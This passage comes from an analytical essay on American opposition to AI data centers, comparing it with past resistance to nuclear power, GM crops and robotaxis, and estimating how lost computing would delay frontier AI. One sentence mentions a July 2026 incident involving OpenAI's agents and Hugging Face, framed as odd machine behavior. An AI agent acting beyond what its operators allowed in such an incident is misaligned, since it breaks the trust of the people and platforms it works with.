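If all 2.3 gigawatts had been due in 2027, losing them would reduce that year's additions by about 6%. By this measure, local moratoria have delayed the American buildout by roughly three weeks, the time builders need to add 2.3 gigawatts at a rate of 38 gigawatts a year. People in a town that stopped a project may still reasonably feel that they won outright.

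The industry may add more than 50 gigawatts of capacity worldwide in 2027, according to a SemiAnalysis forecast in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026). Davis and Olson mistakenly present this as an American figure. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen expect 33.8 gigawatts in the 20 American states with the most planned capacity, and about three-quarters of that is already under construction.

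The investor Brad Gerstner doubts the forecast and has guessed that only about 25 gigawatts will be built. In response, *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) cites 40 campuses totaling more than 24 gigawatts that are at an advanced stage of construction, most of them over halfway done and all due in 2027. Gerstner would be right only if almost none of the several hundred other sites that SemiAnalysis considers well advanced opened that year. Reaching the full 50 gigawatts is less certain, since it also depends on power, labor, equipment and money.

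In spring 2026, news outlets reported that half of the American data center capacity planned for that year would be late or cancelled. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) disputes this figure and traces it to a Bloomberg story about electrical parts from China. Whether or not the figure is right, the story was about an equipment shortage, not protest.

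Demand for finished data centers remains very strong. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that only 1.4% of capacity in the main American markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, despite record construction. Atlanta had overtaken Northern Virginia as the busiest place to build, and local approval had joined power and fiber-optic cable as a constraint on where developers go. With so little capacity vacant, customers have few alternatives when a project is late, and developers have a strong incentive to try again elsewhere.

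### Why risk, delay and cancellation do not add up

A larger estimate came after the midterms. The energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, faced new risk, according to Wilden (2026), in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*. That is about three times the 62.2 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects to open nationwide in 2028, a very busy year, so it must include many projects that are years away and might never open anyway.

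SemiAnalysis estimates that New York's order has delayed nearly 1 gigawatt of capacity. Orennia's 191 gigawatts are only at risk, so adding the two figures would mix actual delays with possible losses. The New York projects may also be among the 2.3 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis found in areas with moratoria, so adding those two figures could count the same projects twice.

A fairer comparison takes into account how likely each outcome is and how long it lasts:

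expected loss = capacity × chance of disruption × length of delay

If one in ten of the 191 gigawatts opens six months late, the expected loss is 191 × 0.1 × 0.5, or about 10 gigawatt-years, the equivalent of 10 gigawatts opening a year late. If half of it opens two years late, the loss is 191 gigawatt-years, 20 times as large, though the headline number is the same. Cancellations are harder to include because the loss depends on whether the developer builds a replacement and how soon.

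The same method gives an upper limit on the effect of the Texas pause. Texas accounts for nearly 30% of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects in 2028. If every Texas project slipped by the four months between Abbott's first order and the December deadline for the audit, the average delay across the country's 2028 additions would be a little over a month. The real figure should be lower, because some projects had enough slack in their schedules to absorb the pause.

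SemiAnalysis considers 2028 much less secure than 2027 because construction has not started on most of the 2028 capacity. Its estimate of the capacity that local restrictions would delay also rose from 1.5 gigawatts in September 2026 to 2.3 gigawatts in October. Both estimates are small, but the forecast depends on the restrictions not spreading much further.

### Electricity bills

Higher electricity bills are among the most common complaints. One resident told local media that the cost of new infrastructure "doesn't go to the developer" but "to the people, the consumers of the utility," as quoted in Fortune. Whether she is right depends on how much a utility has to build for a data center and who pays for it.

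Suppose a utility's plants and power lines cost $1 billion a year and its customers use 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so they pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover that cost. A data center then starts using another 5 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

| What happens | Cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Before the data center | 10 cents |
| The existing plants and lines can cope | 6.7 cents |
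| The utility spends another $800 million a year, and everyone shares the cost | 12 cents |
| The utility spends the $800 million, but the data center never opens | 18 cents |

A new data center can therefore lower everyone's bills where the grid has spare capacity. In this example, bills rise only if serving the data center costs more than $500 million a year. Costs above that level become more likely as data centers get larger and use up the spare capacity. Where power is scarce, data centers can also raise its wholesale price.

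There are signs that data centers are raising household electricity bills. Dominion Energy, the main utility in Virginia, asked regulators for a rate increase of about 15% and attributed it partly to data centers. Regulators may not approve the full increase, and the data centers' share of it could be small or large. Utilities also have to replace old equipment and buy fuel, so a household whose bill goes up cannot tell how much of the increase comes from a nearby data center.

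Regulators can protect households without stopping construction. Michigan regulators approved terms for one utility's customers that use more than 100 megawatts. These customers must sign 15-year contracts, pay for at least 80% of the power they reserve even if they use less, put up collateral, and pay a fee if they leave early. The terms address the last row of the table, in which households pay for plants that nobody needs. The complaint about bills is reasonable where such rules are missing, but it supports charging data centers properly more than banning them.

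Some rural voters in Texas also resented the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, because officials had told them there was no money for schools. Ruddock cites an estimate by the research group Good Jobs First that the exemption's cost is approaching $3.3 billion.

### Water and noise

How much water a data center needs depends mainly on how the operator cools it. Many systems evaporate water, and each liter that evaporates carries away about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat. A data center that uses 100 megawatts gives off 2.4 million kilowatt-hours of heat a day. Removing all of it by evaporation would take about 3.6 million liters, or 950,000 gallons, which is roughly what 3,000 American households use in a day.

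Evaporative systems also need some extra water to flush out salts. Other designs keep their coolant in a closed loop and release the heat into the air, which takes far less water but usually more electricity. Choosing one can satisfy people worried about water but make the electricity problem somewhat worse.

By this calculation, a 100-megawatt data center uses as much electricity as about 80,000 homes, but at most a little more water than 3,000 homes. Water is therefore a smaller issue than electricity nationally, though it can still be serious for a small town, especially in a dry region. A campus the size of Project West would need as much water as 19,000 homes if it relied entirely on evaporation for cooling, and a small water system might not have that much to spare.

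Noise and the loss of farmland are real harms too, but they affect people nearby and cannot explain opposition from people who know of no data center near home. Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* (2026) lists fear of losing jobs to AI among communities' worries, alongside bills, noise and water. A data center could pay its full electricity costs and recycle its water without easing that fear.

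### What the industry has offered

Companies have started to make concessions on how they build. Barkin and colleagues report that Amazon Web Services and Google have begun to drop the nondisclosure agreements that kept local officials from discussing projects with residents. Developers also offer to pay for grid upgrades, and some offer credits on household electricity bills. In Australia, for example, the developer AirTrunk proposed a A$37 million community package with a A$3.7 billion data center, or 1% of the price.

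An offer of that size costs a developer much less than a long delay. Interest on the construction loans for a $10 billion campus, at 6% a year, comes to about $50 million for each month the finished building stands idle. A developer could therefore pay a community 1% of the price and still save money if this prevented a delay of just over two months. Towns that pause construction while they negotiate may be able to get considerably more than they have so far.

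The concessions also show why SemiAnalysis worries more about politicians who want a pause than about those who want conditions. A developer can meet a condition by spending money but can only wait out a pause. Of the 20 nominees for governor whose positions SemiAnalysis compared before the midterms, nine wanted a pause and eleven wanted conditions, and each party was about evenly divided.

Some policy researchers also prefer conditions to moratoriums. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that legislators should concentrate on responsible restrictions, because slowing construction will not stop the demand for computing. This argument holds for a single state, since developers can build in another or abroad, but it is less convincing against a short pause that a town uses to write the rules it lacks.

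### Siting decisions at the end of 2026

In early December 2026, a stricter New York bill was on its way to Governor Hochul. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that many upstate residents and environmental advocates want her to sign it. Oregon's pause continues, and a Virginia state senator has proposed a three-year moratorium. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for statewide pauses. Maine's last attempt failed only because of a veto, so this one could turn out differently.

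The federal government has less control over where data centers go. Zoning rests on the states' general power to protect public health and safety, which the federal government lacks. It can speed up its own permits, but a developer with every federal approval still needs a site that local rules allow. States can override local rules much more easily, as West Virginia has done.

The most important decision is probably in Texas, where Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa campaigned for a moratorium until the legislature protects household bills, gives communities a say and ends the tax breaks. The regular session runs from January 12 to May 31, 2027. A freeze on approvals from when she takes office in January until the session ends would last a little over four months and delay the country's 2028 additions by an average of at most about six weeks. A freeze kept in place until new laws took effect in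 late summer would last several months longer, and construction has not started on many of the Texas projects due in 2028.

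## The cases compared: how much delay, and against which risks

Public resistance has kept genetically modified crops off most European fields for more than 25 years, but it has probably delayed American robotaxis by only a few months. The table below compares the cases, with rough estimates of the delay that resistance itself added.

| What people resisted | Main route | Delay due to resistance | Rival causes | Where the activity went |
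|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic elevators | Riders' refusal | A few years at most in a typical building | Poor controls before 1950, the Depression, war | Nowhere |
| Automatic telephone exchanges | Hardly any resistance | Close to none | Cost, AT&T's dependence on operators | Nowhere |
| Nuclear power in the US | Lawsuits, safety rules, state and local refusals | Slower construction from about 1971, some lost projects | Weak demand, high interest rates, bad management | Coal, later gas |
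| Nuclear power in Germany | The Green party, legislation | Reactors closed about a decade earlier than planned in 2010 | The Fukushima accident | Coal plants, imported electricity |
| GM crops in Europe | Supermarkets, national governments | More than 25 years so far | Little benefit to shoppers | The Americas, which export GM feed to Europe |
| Police facial recognition | City bans | Seven years in San Francisco, slight nationally | San Francisco's police had already stopped testing it | Other agencies and vendors |
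| Driverless taxis | Drivers' organizations, a state legislature | At least a year in New York State, a few months nationally | Unfinished technology | Other cities |
| AI data centers | Local moratoria, state pauses | About three weeks of national construction, possibly more in 2028 | Grid connections, equipment shortages | Other counties, existing campuses |

Some other causes of delay matter more than public resistance, even where opponents are winning. Clark and Halsey (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, cite a tally of 25 data center projects that opponents stopped in 2025, up from six in 2024. They still consider grid connections a much bigger obstacle than local approval. The largest companies would rather expand existing campuses than look for new sites, so opponents mostly delay smaller firms.

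### What went with a lasting brake

The people who rejected nuclear power in Germany and GM crops in Europe gave up fairly little, because substitutes were available. Supermarkets could buy non-GM soy, and Germany could burn coal and import electricity, although the smoke harmed the people who breathed it. But substitutes alone are not enough to stop a technology. Robotaxis have spread in the United States even though every American city has human taxi drivers.

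Fixed sites help opponents because everyone knows which meeting to attend. But blocking one site doesn't block the technology, because the developer can try elsewhere. If a project needs five separate approvals and has an 80% chance of getting each, it will get all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If a developer instead needs only one of five counties to agree, and each has an 80% chance of refusing, all five will refuse about a third of the time, so the developer will find a site about two-thirds of the time.

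Both calculations assume that the decisions are independent, but counties copy one another's moratoria, which makes it more likely that all of them refuse. Still, the calculations roughly explain why campaigners did so much better against GM crops than against data centers. A new GM crop needed approval from the European Union, which a minority of governments could withhold for the whole market, while an American town can refuse a data center only for itself.

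An accident helps opponents most when people blame the whole industry for it. Fukushima counted against every reactor in Germany, whereas the Uber and Cruise collisions mainly hurt those two companies. Opponents also benefit from having organized beforehand, as the German Greens had. But they don't need an accident, as the campaign against genetically modified crops showed.

Public resistance was least effective against uses that opponents could not see or that benefited the user directly. Detectives could get around Austin's ban on facial recognition by emailing a colleague in the suburbs to ask for a search. Once robotaxis are legal, a company needs only the minority of people who want a ride, and those riders don't need anyone else's agreement. Building owners who installed automatic elevators saved the operators' wages, so they had good reason to wait for nervous passengers to get used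 to them.

### What eight cases can prove

Eight cases are too few to prove much of this. Suppose that four of them count as lasting brakes and four as weak ones, and that some feature appears in four of the eight. If the feature had nothing to do with the outcome, there would still be a 1 in 70 chance that it appeared in exactly the four lasting cases. The discussion above considers seven features: fixed sites, veto points, substitutes, accidents, private use, benefits to users and easy relocation. Even if all seven were irrelevant, there would be a nearly 10% chance that at least one matched perfectly, and in fact none of them does.

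The cases also influenced one another. Green parties in government helped to end nuclear power in Germany and block GM crops in Europe, so their strength explains the two most lasting brakes about as well as anything in the list. All eight cases are well known, which makes them a poor sample of everything people have resisted.

The conditions are better treated as guesses to check against new cases. For example, if easy relocation matters most, one long pause in Texas should delay data centers more than hundreds of town moratoria have.

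### Dread, unfamiliarity and what comes to mind

Resistance can last for decades even when it targets the wrong danger. In the 1970s, when engineers were puzzled that the public feared nuclear power more than cars, psychologists in Oregon began studying how lay people judge danger. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues surveyed 76 members of the League of Women Voters and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power.

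Some participants ranked the items by the risk of dying. They gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others against it, so that a 200 meant 20 times as risky. Others scored the benefits to society in the same way. Everyone then judged how much safer each item would have to be, or how much riskier it could be, to count as acceptable. Finally, they rated each risk on nine seven-point scales:

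- whether people take it voluntarily
- whether death comes immediately or later
- how well the people exposed to it understand it
- how well science understands it
- whether skill or care can prevent harm
- how new it is
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people think about it calmly or dread it
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Ratings on many of these scales were correlated, and two dimensions could summarize them. The researchers called one "dread risk", for harms that seem catastrophic, fatal and instinctively frightening, and the other "unknown risk", for harms that seem new, involuntary, delayed and poorly understood.

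*Rating the Risks* used the same 30 items to compare lay people with experts. The experts' ratings followed annual deaths so closely that the experts seem to have treated "risk" and "deaths per year" as the same thing. The ratings of League members and students followed deaths only moderately, but could be predicted almost perfectly from how much people dreaded each item, how lethal they thought it was, and how many deaths they expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one.

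Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of every scale, and League members and students rated it the riskiest of all 30 items. Nearly 40% of respondents expected it to cause more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it in a given year. The official figures were also open to some doubt, because a review committee was certain that the study had understated its uncertainty, and "prompt" deaths leave out later cancers.

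These perceptions have barely changed. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 survey with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013. Participants ranked the 30 risks in almost the same order, although dread now had more influence. Nuclear power scored 64, above smoking (56) and motor vehicles (50), both of which kill far more Americans. The sample was small, and paying $3 for about 90 minutes does not encourage careful answers, but random answers would be very unlikely to reproduce the old ranking.

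*A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* raises a more serious objection. It argues that dread and the other qualities explain only about 20% of the variation in individual people's perceptions of risk, and that the much stronger results came from averaging people's ratings. For example, if a risk's qualities explain 20% of the variation between single ratings and the other 80% comes from personal differences that cancel out, then averaging over 76 people raises the explained share to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80/76), or 95%.

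Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, agree that averaging inflates these relationships. But they point out that most studies that avoided averaging had also switched from comparing hazards to comparing people, so the switch might explain their weaker results. Both comparisons matter for public resistance, because averages may help explain why reactors alarm the public more than X-rays do but poorly predict which residents will attend a hearing.

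People also judge how common something is by how easily they can recall or imagine an example, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe experiments in which people estimated how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. People usually knew which causes were the most and least common, but they overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many. They also thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, when stroke killed about 11 times as many.

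Newspapers had a similar bias. Disease killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, but two American papers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on disease. People also tended to overestimate deaths from the causes that got more coverage than their death tolls warranted, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.85 for the two papers. Slovic and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that newspapers misled their readers, because editors may also print what readers already care about.

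Dangers that nobody mentions are easy to overlook. In another experiment, students saw a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start, and estimated the share of failures due to each. Those who saw the full diagram put 8% of failures under "all other problems". Others saw a version with half of the branches missing and should have put about 47% there, but they put only about twice as much as the first group. Professional mechanics did almost as badly, so expertise offers little protection against an incomplete list.

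### What a death count leaves out

Slovic and colleagues argued that the public's fear of nuclear power was partly reasonable, because experts disagreed about the facts and had been badly wrong before, as when doctors irradiated children's enlarged tonsils. They also listed things people care about that summary statistics leave out, including whether a risk is voluntary, whether people can control it, and whether those who bear it also benefit.

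A death count gives the same weight to the death of a motorcyclist who accepted the danger and the death of a chemical plant's neighbor who was never asked. Someone can think the neighbor's death is worse without miscounting. The same reasoning applies to a town that gets the noise from a data center while the profits go elsewhere, even if nobody there is likely to die from it.

The US government spends over $100 billion a year fighting terrorism, which kills about as many Americans as lightning and accidents with home appliances, according to Friedman (2018), in *Priorities for Preventive Action*. Friedman studied Americans' reactions to 100 risks and argues that their priorities mainly reflect values, such as a belief that some victims deserve more protection than others. Many scholars instead think that voters support such priorities because they misjudge how large the risks are.

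Scholars disagree about how the law should treat such judgments. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein would rely more on expert cost-benefit analysis. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, reply that disputes over risk express conflicting cultural values, which cost-benefit analysis hides. They concede that hiding these values may protect the law from divisive politics. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, still argue that a real commitment to democracy rules out dismissing lay perceptions as faulty reasoning.

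This is a good defense of people's values but a poor one of their factual mistakes. No safety record can resolve residents' complaint that nobody consulted them about a reactor, but one may well be relevant if they oppose the reactor because they expect 100,000 deaths. Many people object for both reasons, and one way to separate the two is to ask whether they would still object if the facts were reassuring.

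### Danger and visibility in each case

People may resist a technology because it poses a real risk, because it is a convenient target for a real grievance, or because they mistakenly fear it. Most of the cases involve more than one of these reasons.

| Case | Measured harm | Visibility of the feared harm | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic elevators | No recorded rise in crime | High, since passengers rode without an operator | Mostly mistaken fear |
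| Nuclear power | Small in normal operation, with rare serious accidents | High after an accident | A real risk that many people overestimated |
| GM food | No substantiated harm to health | Invisible in food, vivid in the news | Mistaken fear about health, and a real grievance about food safety |
| Police facial recognition | At least 15 wrongful arrests | Low until an arrest became news | A real risk, correctly targeted |
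| Driverless taxis | 82% fewer injury crashes for Waymo than for human drivers | High, since crashes and blocked roads are public | Mistaken about Waymo's safety on city streets, reasonable about drivers' jobs |
| AI data centers | Noise, local water use, higher bills in some places | High | Real local harms, plus wider worries about AI |

GM food shows how people can direct a real grievance at a convenient target. The mad cow scandal had given the British good reason to distrust official assurances about food, and GM soy was a food they could refuse.

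Measured harm is a poor guide to how long resistance lasted. The campaign against GM food won the longest delay although reviewers found no harm to health, while police use of facial recognition kept growing despite well-documented wrongful arrests. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why risks that experts consider minor often cause strong public concern. They argued that concern depends less on the hazard itself than on how it interacts with psychology, institutions and culture. This fits GM food quite well, since the campaign drew more on earlier food scares and publicity stunts than on evidence about health.

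Visible harms can be real. Robert Williams's arrest was, and it led Detroit to change its rules. A visible harm gives campaigners a victim, a culprit and often an obvious remedy. The harms of refusing a technology, such as the deaths from coal smoke in Germany, rarely provide any of these.

### What Americans fear from AI

Americans became more opposed to local data centers in 2026 but not more negative about AI. Between February–March and June–July, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% and support fell from 21% to 14%, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Over the same period, the share who expected AI to harm the country over the next decade went from 42% to 39%, a change that could be due to chance. The share who thought the government had done too little to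 regulate AI stayed at 68%.

The newer survey, of 1,320 adults, has a margin of error of 3.5 points, so a 12-point rise on a repeated question is solid evidence of a change. Comparisons with other polls are less reliable. Clark and Halsey had already found more than 60% opposed in December 2025, but only after telling respondents how much water and electricity a large data center uses.

In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centers did not track people's views of AI. Among heavy AI users, 29% expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. Yet 60% of heavy users opposed a local data center, almost the same as the 64% of non-users. This is evidence against the view, held by many commentators, that data centers stand in for AI itself. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026), for example, calls them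 the most visible manifestation of AI and a proxy for public feedback on it.

This counts against a simple version of the proxy theory, in which people oppose data centers because they dislike AI, but a weaker version could still be true. Many Americans were already uneasy about AI, and the campaign may have given them a way to act on it, which would raise opposition to data centers without changing anyone's opinion of AI. Clark and Halsey also found, in December 2025, that people who used AI more supported data centers more. Either the pattern changed within months or it depends on how pollsters ask the question.

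An experiment in the December survey suggests that a poor sense of scale isn't the main reason people oppose the data center either. Some respondents learned that its monthly water use would supply seven golf courses, and others that its electricity would supply 100,000 homes or one new aluminum smelter. These comparisons made little difference to their opposition.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center also asked whether AI would help or hurt in 13 areas. The table gives the eight results the center reported in detail. Each figure is the percentage who expect a positive effect minus the percentage who expect a negative one.

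| Area | Net expectation |
|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | +41 |
| Government services | −7 |
| Education and skills | −11 |
| US competition with China | −38 |
| Accuracy of news and information online | −39 |
| Employment and jobs | −46 |
| Children's safety online | −50 |
| Privacy and data security | −63 |

Medical research was the only one of the 13 where more people expected AI to help than to hurt. Privacy came last, with 6% expecting AI to help and 69% expecting it to hurt. These answers don't measure how much harm people expect, so someone who thinks AI will slightly reduce privacy counts the same as someone who fears a police state.

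*Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, which reviews earlier American surveys, reports that the public is concerned about existential threats from AI as well as lost jobs. It also finds that more people are concerned than excited about AI, though many feel both equally. But in experiments with 10,800 people, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that respondents considered AI much more capable of causing immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, than existential ones, and much more likely to cause them.

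The availability heuristic fits the results better than the psychology of dread does. An AI catastrophe would be involuntary, new, poorly understood, hard to control and deadly to large numbers of people, so according to the dread theory it ought to alarm people more than almost anything on the 1978 list. But most people can recall a data breach or a fake video, while nobody can recall an AI catastrophe. People may also simply be right that everyday harms are more likely.

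The severity ratings are harder to defend. Respondents rated the impact of existential risks, if these occurred, about the same as that of immediate risks, yet human extinction seems much worse than misinformation. Perhaps the scale, which stops at 10, was too short to show the difference, or perhaps people were rating how serious each topic felt.

### Is the backlash a moral panic?

A moral panic is an outbreak of public alarm far larger than the harm that prompted it, usually directed at a scapegoat. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, by Sasha Luccioni and Travis LaCroix, argues that the reaction to AI has become an unusual moral panic. Classic moral panics targeted marginal groups and were spread by outsiders such as politicians and newspapers, but the companies that make AI help to spread the alarm about it.

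The argument starts from the word "AI", which can mean a chatbot, a small program that reads scans, a data center or a superintelligence that doesn't exist. When protesters attack "AI" in general, they treat all of these as one powerful agent that acts by itself. Luccioni and LaCroix think this helps the companies, because a product that might destroy civilization seems impressive and a machine that acts by itself can be blamed for its makers' decisions. They object, for instance, that people discussed a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face as odd machine behavior rather than as a failure of corporate security. Meanwhile, they argue, pollution, surveillance and lost work get less attention, and laws that try to govern "AI" as one thing fail.

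The claim about distraction is the easiest to test, and experiments by Hoes and Gilardi count against it. In early and mid-2024, they showed people in the United States and Britain five news headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms.

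In the second of the three experiments, one result pointed the other way. People who had read existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third experiment, which was larger, with 4,800 people, found no such drop. In the first, the same kind of headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm.

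These experiments cannot refute the whole argument, because they measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, and much of the complaint is about what newspapers print and how legislators spend their time. A legislature that holds ten hearings on extinction may hold fewer on surveillance, even if voters care about both.

Catastrophe may also be worth discussing whether or not doing so distracts people. *Big bang, low bar* disputes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and discuss present risks. As the paper's title suggests, a large enough harm deserves attention even when it is fairly unlikely.

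The public also seems less confused than the argument implies. People who expect AI to help medical research but damage privacy are distinguishing between its uses. Public fear doesn't seem to have helped the companies lately, either. Brookings reports that the pro-AI political committee Leading the Future started with $140 million, including a reported $50 million each from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president. The industry probably wouldn't need to spend so much if alarm were working in its favor. Fear of superintelligence might still attract investors, but fear of higher bills only hurts the industry in elections.

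Luccioni and LaCroix exempt much of the actual resistance from their criticism. They describe data center moratoria, strikes and copyright lawsuits as direct reactions to material harms, so their criticism applies better to slogans about AI than to a town worried about its wells. It is strongest where vague language ends up in the rules. Many local moratoria don't define what they pause, and even a clear limit can fail to separate data centers by use, which is the distinction that matters. New York's order applies to any new data center that needs more than 50 megawatts, whether it will train a frontier model or store hospital records.

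## Whether public resistance could pace frontier AI

Public resistance could slow frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, by reducing demand, limiting the supply of computing power, or restricting what companies may develop. Refusal to use AI has not visibly slowed development, and blocked data centers have probably delayed the American buildout by a few weeks. A legal limit on development could cause a much longer delay, but no American law sets one yet.

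### Distrust and use

More than a billion people use AI, despite the distrust that polls find. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, describe an October 2026 poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. People can easily think AI is moving too fast and still use a chatbot, because giving it up would deprive them of a useful tool without slowing anyone's research.

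Even a large boycott would do little to stop development, because a company can train a model and use it internally without selling it. This is called internal deployment, and it can happen before a public release or without one. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released by early December. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

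Companies also use their models to help build the next ones. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied this at Anthropic and found that the company was developing AI twice as quickly as a year earlier, even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown. The estimate is rough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the range at about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence of the cause.

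People can't refuse a system they don't know about. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that outsiders cannot see what goes on inside AI companies. It proposes publishing how much of a company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power.

Customers still matter indirectly, because their payments help to buy computing. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of where companies build data centers, estimates that a 100-megawatt data center full of recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month. A boycott that left such buildings idle would therefore be costly. But investors can cover a shortfall for a long time if they expect a large enough payoff. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least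 $30 billion from investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### What lost computing costs in time

Suppose that computing capacity doubles every D months and resistance removes a fraction f of it. The industry then reaches any given level of capacity late by

delay = D × log₂(1 / (1 − f))

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to make up the loss. If D is 12 months, recovering from the loss of half the capacity takes one doubling, or 12 months. After a 20% loss, capacity has to grow by a factor of 1.25 to recover, which takes about a third of a doubling, or 3.9 months. Recovering from a 2% loss takes about ten days.

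A doubling time of 12 months is only a round number. SemiAnalysis expects American builders to add 38 gigawatts of capacity in 2027 and 62.2 gigawatts in 2028, an increase of 64%. If total capacity grew at the same rate, it would double about every 17 months, and a 20% loss would mean a delay of 5.5 months. But gigawatts measure electricity, and newer chips do more computing per watt, so computing power should double faster. If it doubles every six months, the same loss would mean a delay of less than two months.

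Local moratoria are likely to delay about 6% of the American capacity due in 2027. That is a smaller share of total capacity, so the 2% example is closest to what local opponents have achieved so far. Losing 20% would require something like a lasting freeze in Texas, with no replacement capacity built elsewhere.

The formula describes a one-time loss, after which capacity grows at its old rate and the delay stays the same. Slower growth is more serious because the delay keeps getting longer. If the doubling time rises from 12 months to 15, the delay is three months after the first doubling and a year after the fourth, so a 16-fold increase takes 60 months instead of 48.

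Blocking the same share of new data centers every year does not necessarily slow growth in this sense. If opponents stop a fifth of each year's additions but the additions keep growing at the old rate, total capacity settles at about 80% of what it would have been, and the delay is still 3.9 months. Growth slows only if the losses compound, for example because companies pay for new data centers with the earnings from old ones.

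### Better algorithms

Better algorithms let a company reach the same capability with less computation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

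By December 2025, OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the site can complete 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. Blocking the next data center therefore can't stop companies from training models that require this much computing.

Algorithmic progress also lets companies recover from a loss sooner. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If capacity doubles in a year while algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined effect is equivalent to a sixfold increase in computing, or a doubling every 4.6 months. This doubling time replaces D in the formula.

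| Computing lost | Delay without algorithmic progress | Delay if algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Delay if algorithms improve 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3 months | 0.1 months | Under 0.1 months |
| 20% | 3.9 months | 1.5 months | 0.6 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 4.6 months | 1.7 months |

The last two columns assume that algorithms would improve just as fast with less computing. That is probably wrong, because researchers need computing to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

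software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

With 20% less computing for research, progress runs at 0.8^0.45, or about 90%, of its old speed, so a year's worth of progress takes 13.3 months. With half the computing, it runs at 73%, and a year's worth takes 16.4 months. A lasting shortage of research computing therefore causes a delay that grows every year.

This calculation holds research labor constant. AI systems now do some of that labor and need chips too, so the real effect could be larger. It could also be smaller, because a company short of computing power can cut customers' share before researchers'. Tadepalli thinks the importance of research computing favors regulations that restrict it directly.

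Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives another reason not to treat algorithms and computing as separate. Many algorithmic improvements help more as training runs get larger. In a hypothetical example, one technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a large one 4 times as efficient. A company held to smaller runs would also gain less from its algorithms. Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so his account does not imply that losing it would be harmless.

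### Data centers that move abroad

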